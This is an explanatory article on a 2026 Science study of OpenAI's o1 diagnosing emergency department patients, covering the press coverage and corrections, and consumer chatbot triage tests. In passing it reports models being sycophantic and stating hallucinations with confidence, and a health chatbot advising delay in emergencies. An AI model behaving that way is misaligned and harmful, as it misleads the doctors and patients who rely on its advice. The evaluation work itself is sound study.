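# Reactions to the Science study of OpenAI's o1 on emergency department cases, and what it means for clinical use

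## What the study tested and what it found

On 30 April 2026 the journal *Science* published a study comparing doctors with o1, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. An LLM is an AI system that learns from text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The researchers gave o1 the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, and asked for a short list of possible diagnoses for each. Using only the notes a nurse takes when a patient arrives, o1 listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67% of the patients. Two experienced doctors with the same notes did so for 55% and 50%.

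*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments, the last of which is the emergency department test. Most of the team work at Beth Israel, Harvard Medical School and Stanford. Adam Rodman, an internal medicine specialist at Beth Israel and one of the three senior authors, is also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Another author, Eric Horvitz, works for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI.

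Researchers have tested diagnostic computer programs on difficult written cases since 1959, when Ledley and Lusted proposed the method in *Science*. The favourite source has been the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes accounts of puzzling real patients for an expert to reason through. A doctor has already chosen what to include in these accounts, so a program that scores well on them might not do as well on a hospital's actual records. The emergency department experiment was meant to address this problem. Rodman told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic performance is "not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms" and holds up on real clinical data.

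In December 2024 the team posted the study as a preprint, a version released before journal review, under a much bolder title. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) concluded that LLMs had reached superhuman performance on general medical reasoning. *Science* received the manuscript on 2 June 2025 and accepted it on 23 February 2026, by which time "superhuman" no longer appeared in the title or text. The published conclusion is about performance on tests, stating that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning".

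The study used o1 in the emergency department experiment and an earlier version, o1-preview, in the other five experiments. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. They were its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Both were old by the time the paper was published. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*, Thomas Buckley, one of the paper's two first authors, called o1's release date "kind of like ancient history now in machine learning time".

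### The emergency department experiment

A later revision of the preprint has the fullest account of the method. Over a two-week period, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department and were then admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The sample excluded patients who were sent home or admitted to a surgical ward. The researchers could not retrieve one patient's data, which left 79, and the published analysis includes 76.

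All of this took place on existing records. According to Smithsonian magazine, the experiment had no effect on anyone's care.

For each patient, the team used the record as it stood at three moments, which they call touchpoints. One is triage, when a nurse assesses the patient on arrival and decides how soon they must see a doctor. At that point the record contains only the patient's age and sex, main complaint, the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis, an urgency score, how the patient arrived, and the first vital signs.

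By the end of the emergency doctor's evaluation there is a good deal more. The record now has the history of the illness, the physical examination, laboratory results, reports on any scans, and the doctor's own account of the medical decision-making. Often the author of these notes was a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. In that case the record also included what the attending physician had added. (An attending physician, in the US, is a fully trained doctor who carries final responsibility for a patient.)

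At admission, the hospital team takes its own history, examines the patient again, and writes an "assessment and plan", which records what they think is wrong and what they plan to do about it. The doctors and models being tested at this stage were therefore partly reading other doctors' conclusions, which probably accounts for some of the rise in all their scores.

OpenAI's o1, its earlier model GPT-4o and two attending internists each reviewed the records and produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of at most five conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. The authors describe these lists as second opinions, meaning independent judgements for a treating doctor who still makes the decision. Neither internist was an emergency physician. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident who writes the newsletter youcanknowthings,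 regards that choice as a serious flaw.

Rodman and Zahir Kanjee, both attending internists and study authors, each read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits after the hospital stay, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They met to resolve any disagreements. The same two doctors then graded the lists against these diagnoses.

Doctors and language models write differently, so the team disguised the lists so that the graders would not know who had written each one. A pattern-matching script first extracted the individual diagnoses from each answer. Then another language model, running on local machines, spelled out the abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". The result was a plain ranked list of up to five diagnoses. Adrian Haimovich, an emergency physician on the team, compared 100 of the disguised lists with their originals and found one failure, in which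 the process had turned the diagnoses into a list of follow-up tests. The team disguised that list by hand.

To check the blinding, Rodman and Kanjee also tried to guess where each list came from. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded. This seems mostly right, but the first grader could evidently still identify the source of some lists. That grader guessed correctly 15.2% of the time. If that is a share of all the lists, as it appears to be, the grader guessed wrong on only about 1% of them and was nearly always right when making a guess, which happened on about one list in six.

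The grades are Bond scores, which run from 0 to 5 and measure how close a differential diagnosis comes to the true one. A 5 means the exact diagnosis is on the list, and a 0 means nothing on the list is close. The study counted a 4 or 5 as a success. Position on the list doesn't affect the score. In one of the NEJM cases in the preprint, for example, the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model listed anthrax of the skin first and the *Erysipelothrix* infection third, and the list earned a 5. The older model GPT-4 offered nine other possibilities for the same patient, most of them infections of the skin and soft tissue, and earned a 3.

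Grading these lists involves judgement, and Rodman and Kanjee gave the same score to 496 of 911 (54%). Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51, which the authors call moderate. The two discussed their disagreements and agreed on final scores.

The table gives the share of patients for whom each reader's list scored 4 or 5. The numbers in brackets are patient counts out of 76, calculated from the published percentages.

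| Touchpoint | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

o1 came first at every touchpoint, and its lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at triage and at the emergency doctor's evaluation, but not at admission. At admission, o1 led Physician 1 by only two patients, and Physician 1 led Physician 2 by seven. GPT-4o did worse than o1 overall.

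The preprint's figures, for 79 patients, are all one to three percentage points lower than the published ones. At triage, for instance, o1 scored 65.8% and the doctors 54.4% and 48.1%; at admission, the figures were 79.7%, 75.9% and 68.4%. The main text of the *Science* paper does not give a reason for having three fewer patients. This hardly affects the comparison, because none of the nine results changes by more than one patient, which suggests that the missing three were mostly patients whom nobody had diagnosed correctly. The published paper narrows the preprint's claim that both language models "consistently outperformed humans" to o1 alone, at "multiple touchpoints".

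One patient became the standard example of what the model could catch. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, who improved with treatment at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The model picked out a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease in which the body attacks its own tissues, from the patient's record and correctly suggested that inflammation from the lupus was making the symptoms worse.

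Press accounts disagree about where the inflammation was. Michigan Public, carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, places it in the heart, while Medical Brief, reprinting a passage from the *Guardian*, places it in the lungs. Lupus can inflame the lining of either organ, so both versions are medically plausible, and the main text of the *Science* paper does not mention the case. The accounts agree that the clue was an old diagnosis in the chart and that everyone was focused on the clot. They are less clear on whether the two internists in the experiment also missed the clue, or only the doctors who had treated the patient. The model read the record afterwards, so its finding did not help the patient.

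### The other five experiments

The remaining experiments used written cases and mostly compared o1-preview with scores that doctors had earned in earlier studies, instead of having new doctors do the same tasks. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* by a physician writing as allenlimd, criticises this design.

On 143 cases published in the NEJM, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Because the model might have been trained on some of these cases, the researchers compared cases from before and after its training data ends. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a subset of 70 cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The researchers also asked the model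 which test to order next, and graders judged its choice correct in 87.5% of 136 cases.

NEJM Healer is a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. The researchers used these cases to score how well written answers explained the reasoning behind them, on a ten-point scale called R-IDEA. The o1-preview model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72. The researchers also counted how many cannot-miss diagnoses were named from the triage information. These are conditions that may be unlikely but are dangerous if a doctor overlooks them. In the typical case o1-preview named 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents.

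The largest gap between the model and doctors was on five cases known as Grey Matters. These test management, which means deciding what to do for a patient once there is some idea of the problem, from choosing an antibiotic to discussing the end of life. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 41% for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with the usual reference works and internet search. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* covered a press briefing the day before publication, where first author Peter Brodeur said management is probably harder than diagnosis because it depends on context and subjective factors, so a reasoning model's advantage there was no surprise. People disagree about how far the marking scheme favoured long answers.

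Six "landmark" cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, and their owners have never released them publicly, so that no one can memorise them. On these, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, against 74% for doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 had already scored 92%. With only six cases, the estimate of o1-preview's advantage over the doctors is very imprecise. It was 20 percentage points in the statistical model, with a plausible range from just below zero to 41, and the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.055).

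The last of the five dealt with probabilities. In earlier work, 553 clinicians had estimated how likely a disease was before a test and after its result, for five common situations in primary care. Overall, o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. The new model did much better on the chance of heart disease after a positive stress test, which an expert panel had put at 2 to 11%. Its median estimate in the preprint was 10.9%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-4 and 70% for the clinicians. All three were far off on the chance of urinary tract infection after a positive test. The panel's range was 0 to 8.3%, while the median was 80% for the clinicians and 90% for o1-preview.

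Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed the physician baselines in all experiments. That is a fair description of the averages, but it somewhat overstates the results on the landmark cases and leaves out the cannot-miss diagnoses, where the model had no clear advantage.

### The limitations the authors list

The *Science* paper already includes several of the qualifications that critics later raised. The one its authors stress most is that everything in the study was text. Arjun Manrai, another of the senior authors, said at the press briefing that doctors also listen to the patient, look at chest X-rays and read heart tracings. In the emergency department experiment, the readers got the written report on a scan, so someone else had already interpreted it. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that current models are weaker when they have to reason over inputs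 other than text.

The researchers also acknowledge that they tested the model by itself. Some of the earlier studies that supplied their cases had watched doctors work with a language model, but this one did not, so it has no direct evidence on whether a doctor would do better with o1 than without it. Most of the experiments used a preview model that newer ones had since replaced. The researchers expect newer models to do at least as well, and say that someone should check.

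The study's six experiments test six aspects of clinical reasoning, but researchers have identified dozens of others, some of which may matter more to patients. The cases come from internal and emergency medicine and don't cover, for example, the decision to operate. The emergency patients all came from one hospital, and results could differ elsewhere or with other kinds of patient. A newly arrived emergency patient's chart is messy but short, and Rodman told Michigan Public that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

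The authors call the emergency department experiment a proof of concept. They write that diagnostic accuracy, which they measured, is often not the main concern in an emergency department, where decisions often depend on triage, immediate treatment and "disposition", the choice between sending a patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. They also concede that o1-preview did not always improve on earlier models, citing the cannot-miss diagnoses and the landmark cases. The preprint's limitations included neither this concession nor the warning about text.

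The researchers call for prospective trials, which are planned in advance and follow patients as they are treated, rather than relying on old records. They also want health systems that adopt such tools more widely to monitor safety, efficiency and cost, as well as whether the final diagnosis was correct.

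## How the news reported the result, and what was corrected

### From the press release to the headlines

According to the first sentence of the study's press release, the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called that sentence too optimistic, pointing out that the experiment tested second-opinion lists of diagnoses, not decisions about patients in real time. He was otherwise complimentary, and thought the release and the paper were both careful not to claim that LLMs are safe or competent in real care. The Science Media Centre, a UK press office for science, collected his and other experts' comments for reporters in *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

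Several outlets presented a test of diagnosis lists as a test of emergency work. Harvard Magazine put "Emergency Room Tasks" in its headline and said the test took place "in a live clinical setting", although the researchers used old records. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Delivers More Accurate ER Diagnoses Than Doctors, Harvard Study Finds* credited o1 with "more accurate triage decisions", but o1 made no triage decisions because a nurse had already made them.

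*Science* also ran a news story about the paper, excerpted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. It begins with an imagined emergency department in which an AI agent listens to the consultation, ready to point out the doctor's mistakes, and then describes the actual experiment.

The headline of Angelo (2026), *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, in the US business magazine *Fortune*, ended with a quotation from Peter Brodeur: "We're already at the ceiling". Brodeur was talking about multiple-choice medical exams, which can no longer measure progress because models now score close to 100% on them. In the emergency department experiment, o1 scored only 67% at triage. The article is more accurate than its headline. Angelo correctly described the two doctors as internal medicine physicians and included Brodeur's warning that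 AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do harm.

*AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an item of three short paragraphs on the news site Semafor, gave the scores as 67% for the model and 55% for "physicians". The 55% was the score of the better of the two doctors, so this simplification made the model's lead look smaller. The item did not say that there were only two doctors, that neither worked in emergency medicine, or that there were 76 patients. The only outside opinion came from the head of a medical AI company, who thought doctors should already be using such models.

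Coverage outside the US and UK was just as mixed. The web address of an article on DocCheck, a German site for health professionals, contains "KI schlägt Arzt" ("AI beats doctor") followed by "echt jetzt" ("seriously?"). The article's author correctly called the doctors internists and also described a second study, by Rao and colleagues, in which 21 language models often failed to suggest plausible alternative diagnoses. In New Zealand, B2B News (2026) gave both doctors' scores and mentioned that the model had worked only from text. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, chose a milder headline, *Paging Dr. AI to the ER?* (2026), which continues "Artificial intelligence shows promise in emergency room diagnosis".

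### The corrections

The clearest factual error was in the headline of an NPR report published on 30 April, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (Stone, 2026). No emergency doctors took part in the comparison. The next day, in youcanknowthings, Kristen Panthagani called headlines like this "factually false" and also raised clinical objections to the study.

NPR removed "ER" from the headline on 1 May and added a correction saying that the study compared AI with internal medicine doctors. The correction appears on the copy carried by KMXT, a public radio station in Kodiak, Alaska. Nothing else on that page gives the doctors' specialty, as the article just calls them "two experienced physicians". Panthagani described the change as "Not perfect, but progress".

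TechCrunch, a technology news site, published its article on 3 May. The article's web address still contains the phrase "more accurate diagnoses than emergency room doctors". According to an update on youcanknowthings, TechCrunch later changed the headline and added some of Panthagani's comments.

Neither correction reached all the copies. A page on the website of KVCR, a public radio station in California, carries NPR's original headline, as does *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors*, a post on Slashdot, a discussion site for technology news. Slashdot also repeats the mistake in its own summary, which describes the model as beating "experienced ER doctors" at both diagnosing and managing patients. The management results came from written cases, not the emergency patients.

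### "A genuine step forward"

The *Guardian* attributed the phrase "a genuine step forward" to independent experts and presented it as a judgement on AI's clinical reasoning. Only one of the five experts in the Science Media Centre collection used those words. Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield's School of Mathematical and Physical Sciences, applied them to "the inclusion of real emergency department data". Xing was praising the researchers for testing the model on something harder than published puzzles, and that praise would have applied equally if the model had lost.

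Xing's next sentence introduced two findings that "deserve more scrutiny than they received", and Xing ended by saying that the study does not show AI to be safe for routine use. *Guardian* readers probably took the phrase as an endorsement of the technology by several people. The mistake was easy to check on the day because Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (2026) included the whole comment under Xing's name.

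The *Guardian* was right that independent experts were impressed, but the quotation it attributed to them came from one person and was about the data. Among the other experts, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that the study "moves the field forward", which is close to the *Guardian*'s version, but added that it does not by itself change clinical practice. Harrison edits the journal *NEJM AI* alongside the study's senior authors, and declared this. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary.

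### The caveats in the articles

Many of the articles were more careful than their headlines, but some headlines also included a warning. Gizmodo's was *AI Just Beat Doctors at Diagnosing ER Patients. Don't Get All Excited*. Straight Arrow News followed "AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests" with "but don't expect it to replace your doctor", and Smithsonian magazine's headline had a warning too. NPR explained that the model had only text to work with, and quoted Arjun Manrai saying that the findings did not support replacing doctors "despite what some companies are likely to say".

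In some news stories, the researchers also acknowledged limitations that the paper did not list. Gizmodo reported that Thomas Buckley told the press briefing the team "didn't formally measure the hallucination rate of these models", meaning how often they state invented things as fact. Buckley said that o1 does hallucinate, but that in most cases it suggested something at least helpful.

The paper's abstract also uses the word "outperformed", so it would be unfair to blame reporters for it. The researchers were no more restrained in their interviews and statements. In a statement that both Angelo and B2B News quoted, Manrai said the model had "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines". Rodman told NPR that it "works for making diagnoses in the real world". Even Harrison, who wanted trials before any wide use, began *AI in the Emergency Department: Promising, Powerful but Still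 Unproven*, an article for general readers, by claiming that AI can now outperform doctors at diagnosing emergency patients.

This defence answers the charge of hype better than the charge of inaccuracy. The most common caveat was that AI will not replace doctors, but a reader could accept that and still believe that AI had outperformed emergency doctors at their own job. Before it was corrected, NPR's report gave readers no way to know otherwise.

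### Self-diagnosis and consumer chatbots

Panthagani worried most about how people would act on the headlines. About one in three people now ask AI about their health, according to youcanknowthings, and many of them cite the cost of care as a reason. An emergency visit in the US can cost thousands of dollars. Someone who has read that AI beats emergency doctors might ask a chatbot to save money, then get to the hospital too late or not at all.

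This is a prediction, and Panthagani offered no evidence that the coverage had led anyone to delay care. But the headlines leave out an important difference between the experiment and using a chatbot at home. In the experiment, o1 read notes and vital signs that trained staff had recorded for patients already in hospital. A person at home has to decide what to tell the chatbot, and the most urgent question is whether to go to hospital, which the study did not test.

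Four of the five experts at the Science Media Centre gave similar warnings. Carneiro thought it was too early to use AI for self-diagnosis outside clinical systems with human oversight. Xing said the study gave the public no reason to replace medical advice with freely available tools. Faisal's advice to people thinking of diagnosing themselves was "Don't", except to prepare better questions for their doctor. Faisal leads a project to build a rival medical model, Nightingale AI, and recommended it several times in the same comment. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, was more relaxed. Alderman is leading a project to write a guide for users of health chatbots, and thought the chatbots could help people understand their conditions, as long as people check important decisions with a professional.

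Some evidence already existed about how well a consumer tool handles the decision to seek care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. On 23 February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published the first independent safety evaluation of the tool in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the design. The team wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, and three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. They then varied the details in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or sex, removing their health insurance, or having someone play down the symptoms. This produced 960 conversations.

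ChatGPT Health could tell the person to stay home, see a doctor within a few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now, as Panthagani explained in an earlier post, You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors had. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

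Ramaswamy said the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. Its suicide helpline alerts were also unreliable, and appeared less consistently when users described a specific plan to harm themselves than in lower-risk cases. The researchers did not conclude that people should give up AI health tools, and noted that updates could change the results.

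The 52% figure that most people quote rests on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the data that Ramaswamy's team released and found that only four of the 60 scenarios had the emergency department as the single correct answer. Two were about asthma attacks and two were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each scenario had 16 variations, giving 64 answers, of which 33 (52%) were not urgent enough. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team also disputed the asthma label, since the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

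Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 scenarios to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not retest ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work. Under the original prompt, the model had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. The table shows the results for the four emergency scenarios when the team kept that prompt and when it rewrote the scenarios in a patient's own words.

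| Wording of the scenario | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Single letter | 21% |

The free-text answers scored worst, but none recommended staying home or waiting for weeks. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scoring system counted this as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that test format strongly affects the measured failure rate, and that the original figure does not estimate how the product behaves in ordinary use.

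That seems right, so "misses half of emergencies" is a poor summary of what chatbots do. But that does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. On the asthma scenario without test results, the tool chose the less urgent answer in 15 of 16 variations. The conditional advice in the retest also works only if a frightened or confused patient follows all of it, and the researchers did not observe any patients.

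Tests of other chatbots have found lower rates of under-triage, though with different questions and scoring. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot on 112 written psychiatric cases and found 23 answers that rated an emergency as less urgent. The researchers had asked the chatbots to state their confidence in each answer, and it was "high" for all 23.

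## The authors' case for a second opinion, not a replacement

The researchers behind the *Science* study want to help a doctor who is already treating a patient and may be about to get the diagnosis wrong. They did not have someone using a chatbot at home in mind. Two of the senior authors, Manrai and Rodman, wrote an essay for the health news site STAT, and Harvard's biomedical informatics department has posted an excerpt under the title *Raj Manrai co-wrote this First Opinion piece in STAT*. They cite an estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. About 15 diseases, many of them common, account for half of the serious harm. They write that many of the causes are outside doctors' control, but that human thinking plays a major role.

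### What the authors conclude

Rodman expected the emergency department test to be "a fun experiment" that wouldn't work very well, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), which reproduces Harvard Medical School's announcement. It worked well even though, he said, "We didn't preprocess the data at all". Rodman concludes that the model's diagnostic skill on written cases holds up on real records. He told Narang that this does not mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care", and compared the model to a second set of eyes.

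Manrai does not think the findings mean that AI replaces doctors, but he expects some companies to claim they do. Rodman told Harvard Magazine that he did not want "AI doctor companies" to cut doctors out or minimise their supervision, and that the results do not support doing so. Angelo mentioned an AI system in Utah that was already prescribing medicine with no doctor involved.

As part of his argument, Manrai told Harvard Magazine that people want other people to guide them through life-or-death decisions. Angelo attributes almost the same words to Rodman. Manrai also said that models make mistakes and can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with whoever is using them. Sycophancy would be a serious defect in a second opinion, which is most valuable when it disagrees with the first.

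Neither of them argues that a human will always do better. Rodman expects people to be better at some tasks, AI at others, and a combination of the two at the rest, and says he doesn't yet know which will be which. He objects to replacing doctors mainly because nobody has the evidence to support it yet.

### How an error flag would work

Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use is to catch errors before they happen by detecting "when doctors may be going in the wrong direction". He called this an "E trigger". In patient safety work, an electronic trigger is a program that searches medical records for signs of a possible mistake, such as a patient who returns to hospital soon after going home.

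Rodman gave Narang and Harvard Magazine only an outline, but the likely steps are fairly easy to infer. The doctor examines the patient and writes down a working diagnosis as usual. The model reads the same record in the background, unprompted, and produces its own list of possible diagnoses. A program then compares the two. It flags the case if the doctor's diagnosis is missing from the list, or if the list includes something dangerous that the doctor has not considered. Otherwise, nothing happens. When a case is flagged, the doctor looks at it again and decides whether to change course.

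With the patient who had lupus and a blood clot, for example, a system running in the background might have listed inflammation from the lupus as a possibility, found it missing from the team's plan, and alerted the team while the patient was still getting worse.

Rodman also suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the doctor asks the model for an opinion. He points out that second opinions from colleagues generally improve care. Harvard Magazine cites a 2025 Elsevier study in which 20% of clinicians were already consulting an LLM for second opinions. But a doctor has to feel some doubt before asking. An automatic flag can also reach a doctor who is confident and wrong, though it will sometimes interrupt one who is right.

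The study's scores do not show how often each of these would happen. At triage, o1 had the right diagnosis for 51 of the 76 patients and the better internist had it for 42. o1 may have caught nine that the internist missed and missed none that the internist caught, but the totals would be the same if it caught 34 that the internist missed and missed 25 that the internist caught. A flagging system would be far more annoying in the second case, although it could also catch more errors. The internists were also giving second opinions from the record. Brodeur and colleagues did not compare o1 with the treating doctors' working diagnoses, which is the comparison an error flag would make.

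### Why triage looks promising, and what the model lacks

o1's lead was widest at triage. In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that triage combines the least information with "the most urgency to make the correct decision". Many conditions are still possible at that point, so a model that can quickly suggest a wide range of them might remind a doctor of one that would otherwise not come to mind. Rodman told Harvard Magazine that triage was one of the two most useful places for such a model, because patients often arrive with unclear symptoms and a large, messy record.

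This proposal has two problems. First, the study's evidence on dangerous conditions is weaker than its evidence on diagnosis in general, since o1-preview had no clear advantage on the cannot-miss diagnoses. Second, the model can flag errors only if it has a doctor's diagnosis to check, and at triage there is usually only the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, so the model would have to offer the first list. allenlimd also argues that no clinical decision depends on the triage list alone, since the doctor goes on to examine the patient, order tests and see how treatment works.

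Rodman told Narang that diagnosis involves examining patients, hearing the hesitation in their voices, phoning other people and investigating. He thinks LLMs are very good at combining information "that a physician curates from other sources" and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. But he thinks they are "not at all good" at the other parts of diagnosis, which he considers just as important.

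This qualifies his own point about messy data. Nobody cleaned up the records for the experiment, but nurses and doctors had already looked at the patients and decided what was worth writing down. If a nurse does not record that someone looks grey and sweaty, a model that reads only the notes cannot take that into account.

### Doctor, patient and AI

The "triadic care model" is a more ambitious version of the partnership, involving the doctor, the patient and an AI system. Google DeepMind, where Rodman is a visiting researcher, uses the term for AI agents that deal with patients directly under a supervising physician, who keeps the final judgement. According to Dose of AI's *the proof problem*, DeepMind is evaluating this approach in six countries, including the US, India and Australia. In a blind test on 98 realistic primary care queries, its system made no critical errors in 97. DeepMind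 says the collaborations are for research only and not intended for diagnosis or treatment at this stage.

When an AI reads records in the background to flag errors, the doctor gathers the information and the AI checks the doctor's conclusion. In triadic care, by contrast, the AI may gather some of the information itself, and the doctor checks the AI. This would address one of the gaps Rodman describes, because the system could ask the patient questions. But the doctor would then depend on it for facts as well as suggestions, and the *Science* study didn't test that.

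### Experts who reached a similar view

Ewen Harrison, the Edinburgh professor, told the Science Media Centre that these systems are "starting to look like useful second-opinion tools for clinicians", especially when it is important to consider more possibilities and avoid missing something. He opposes both banning them and letting them "drift into casual use". That drift is well under way. A Royal College of Physicians snapshot, which Harrison cites in his article for general readers, found that 16% of UK doctors used AI tools in clinical practice every day and another 15% every week.

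Harrison disclosed an editorship at *NEJM AI*, where Manrai is founding deputy editor and Rodman is an associate editor. This connection is a reason to give his agreement a little less weight, though he is more critical of the idea of human oversight than the authors are in their interviews. He also warns that a longer list of diagnoses could lead to unnecessary tests, overtreatment and extra work.

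Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona and declared no conflicts of interest, told Science Media Centre Spain that AI should be a "co-pilot". The realistic uses he listed were second opinions, alerts, help with reasoning and support at triage. Miranda expects doctors to spend less effort memorising and listing diagnoses, and more combining complex information, making decisions, dealing with patients and supervising the AI.

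He also thinks a doctor with AI will most likely "clearly outperform either one on its own". One of the study's comparisons gives this prediction little support. On the management cases, doctors using GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

### The Perspective in *Science*

*Science* invited Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia to write a Perspective, a short commentary in the same issue, titled *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?* They largely accept the claim in the title. Cornelisse told The Medical Republic, in *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*, that AI can now reason through messy emergency cases "as well as experienced doctors". But they argue that hospitals need to know much more before using it.

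Hopkins and Cornelisse write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", and that showing physician-level performance on real clinical tasks is much harder. Besides being accurate on a defined task, a clinical system must produce safe and equitable outcomes at a reasonable cost, and someone must be accountable for it and keep monitoring it.

They also point out that people may use a system that is accurate at one task for other tasks. Their example is ChatGPT Health, which answers triage questions even though OpenAI did not design it for clinical triage. They cite the tool's disputed under-triage rate, but their point holds without that figure. A hospital could likewise install a model to check diagnoses and find staff using it to decide who can go home.

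Cornelisse also worries that good average results can hide harm to particular groups. He told The Medical Republic about a healthcare algorithm that systematically allocated too little care to Black patients, affecting millions of people. He said most large models learn mainly from US data, so they may serve Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients poorly. He wants developers to define what a tool is and is not for. He also wants researchers to test it under supervision, with images and sound as well as text, and to measure whether patients do better.

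The Perspective also describes staged certification, modelled on medical training. A system would start as a knowledge assistant, then move to supervised practice, and perhaps eventually work autonomously. Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) had already proposed certifying general-purpose medical AI in *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks*, Cornelisse says, "We do not allow doctors to practise without supervision and evaluation", and he thinks comparable standards should apply to AI.

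The analogy is good but incomplete, because a junior doctor who passes an exam also takes on professional responsibility. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), who are intensive care specialists, write in *Passing is not entrusting* that a language model can pass the exam, but no one can call it to the bedside at 3 a.m. or hold it accountable for a decision. Certification could show that a system is competent without settling who is responsible for its decisions.

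Under staged certification, a system could begin by giving second opinions and later be certified to act autonomously, so "not a replacement" may describe only the early stage, and doctors may not keep the final say in every task. This is compatible with Rodman's view that AI may consistently do some tasks better. At least for the most serious decisions, it is harder to reconcile with Manrai's remark about patients wanting human guidance.

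### Is a second opinion a safe role?

"Second opinion" accurately describes what the study tested, but it also suggests that the arrangement is safe because a doctor can reject bad advice. That safeguard depends on the doctor recognising that the advice is bad. Rodman himself says in AI Nexus Daily's *Can AI Chatbots Reason Like Doctors?* (2026) that the models are "equally convincing whether they are right or wrong". Angelo cites a separate study in which 67% of the doctors who had first advised against treatment changed their minds after an AI disagreed. Whether or not they were right to change, advice with that much influence can do harm even though the doctor formally decides.

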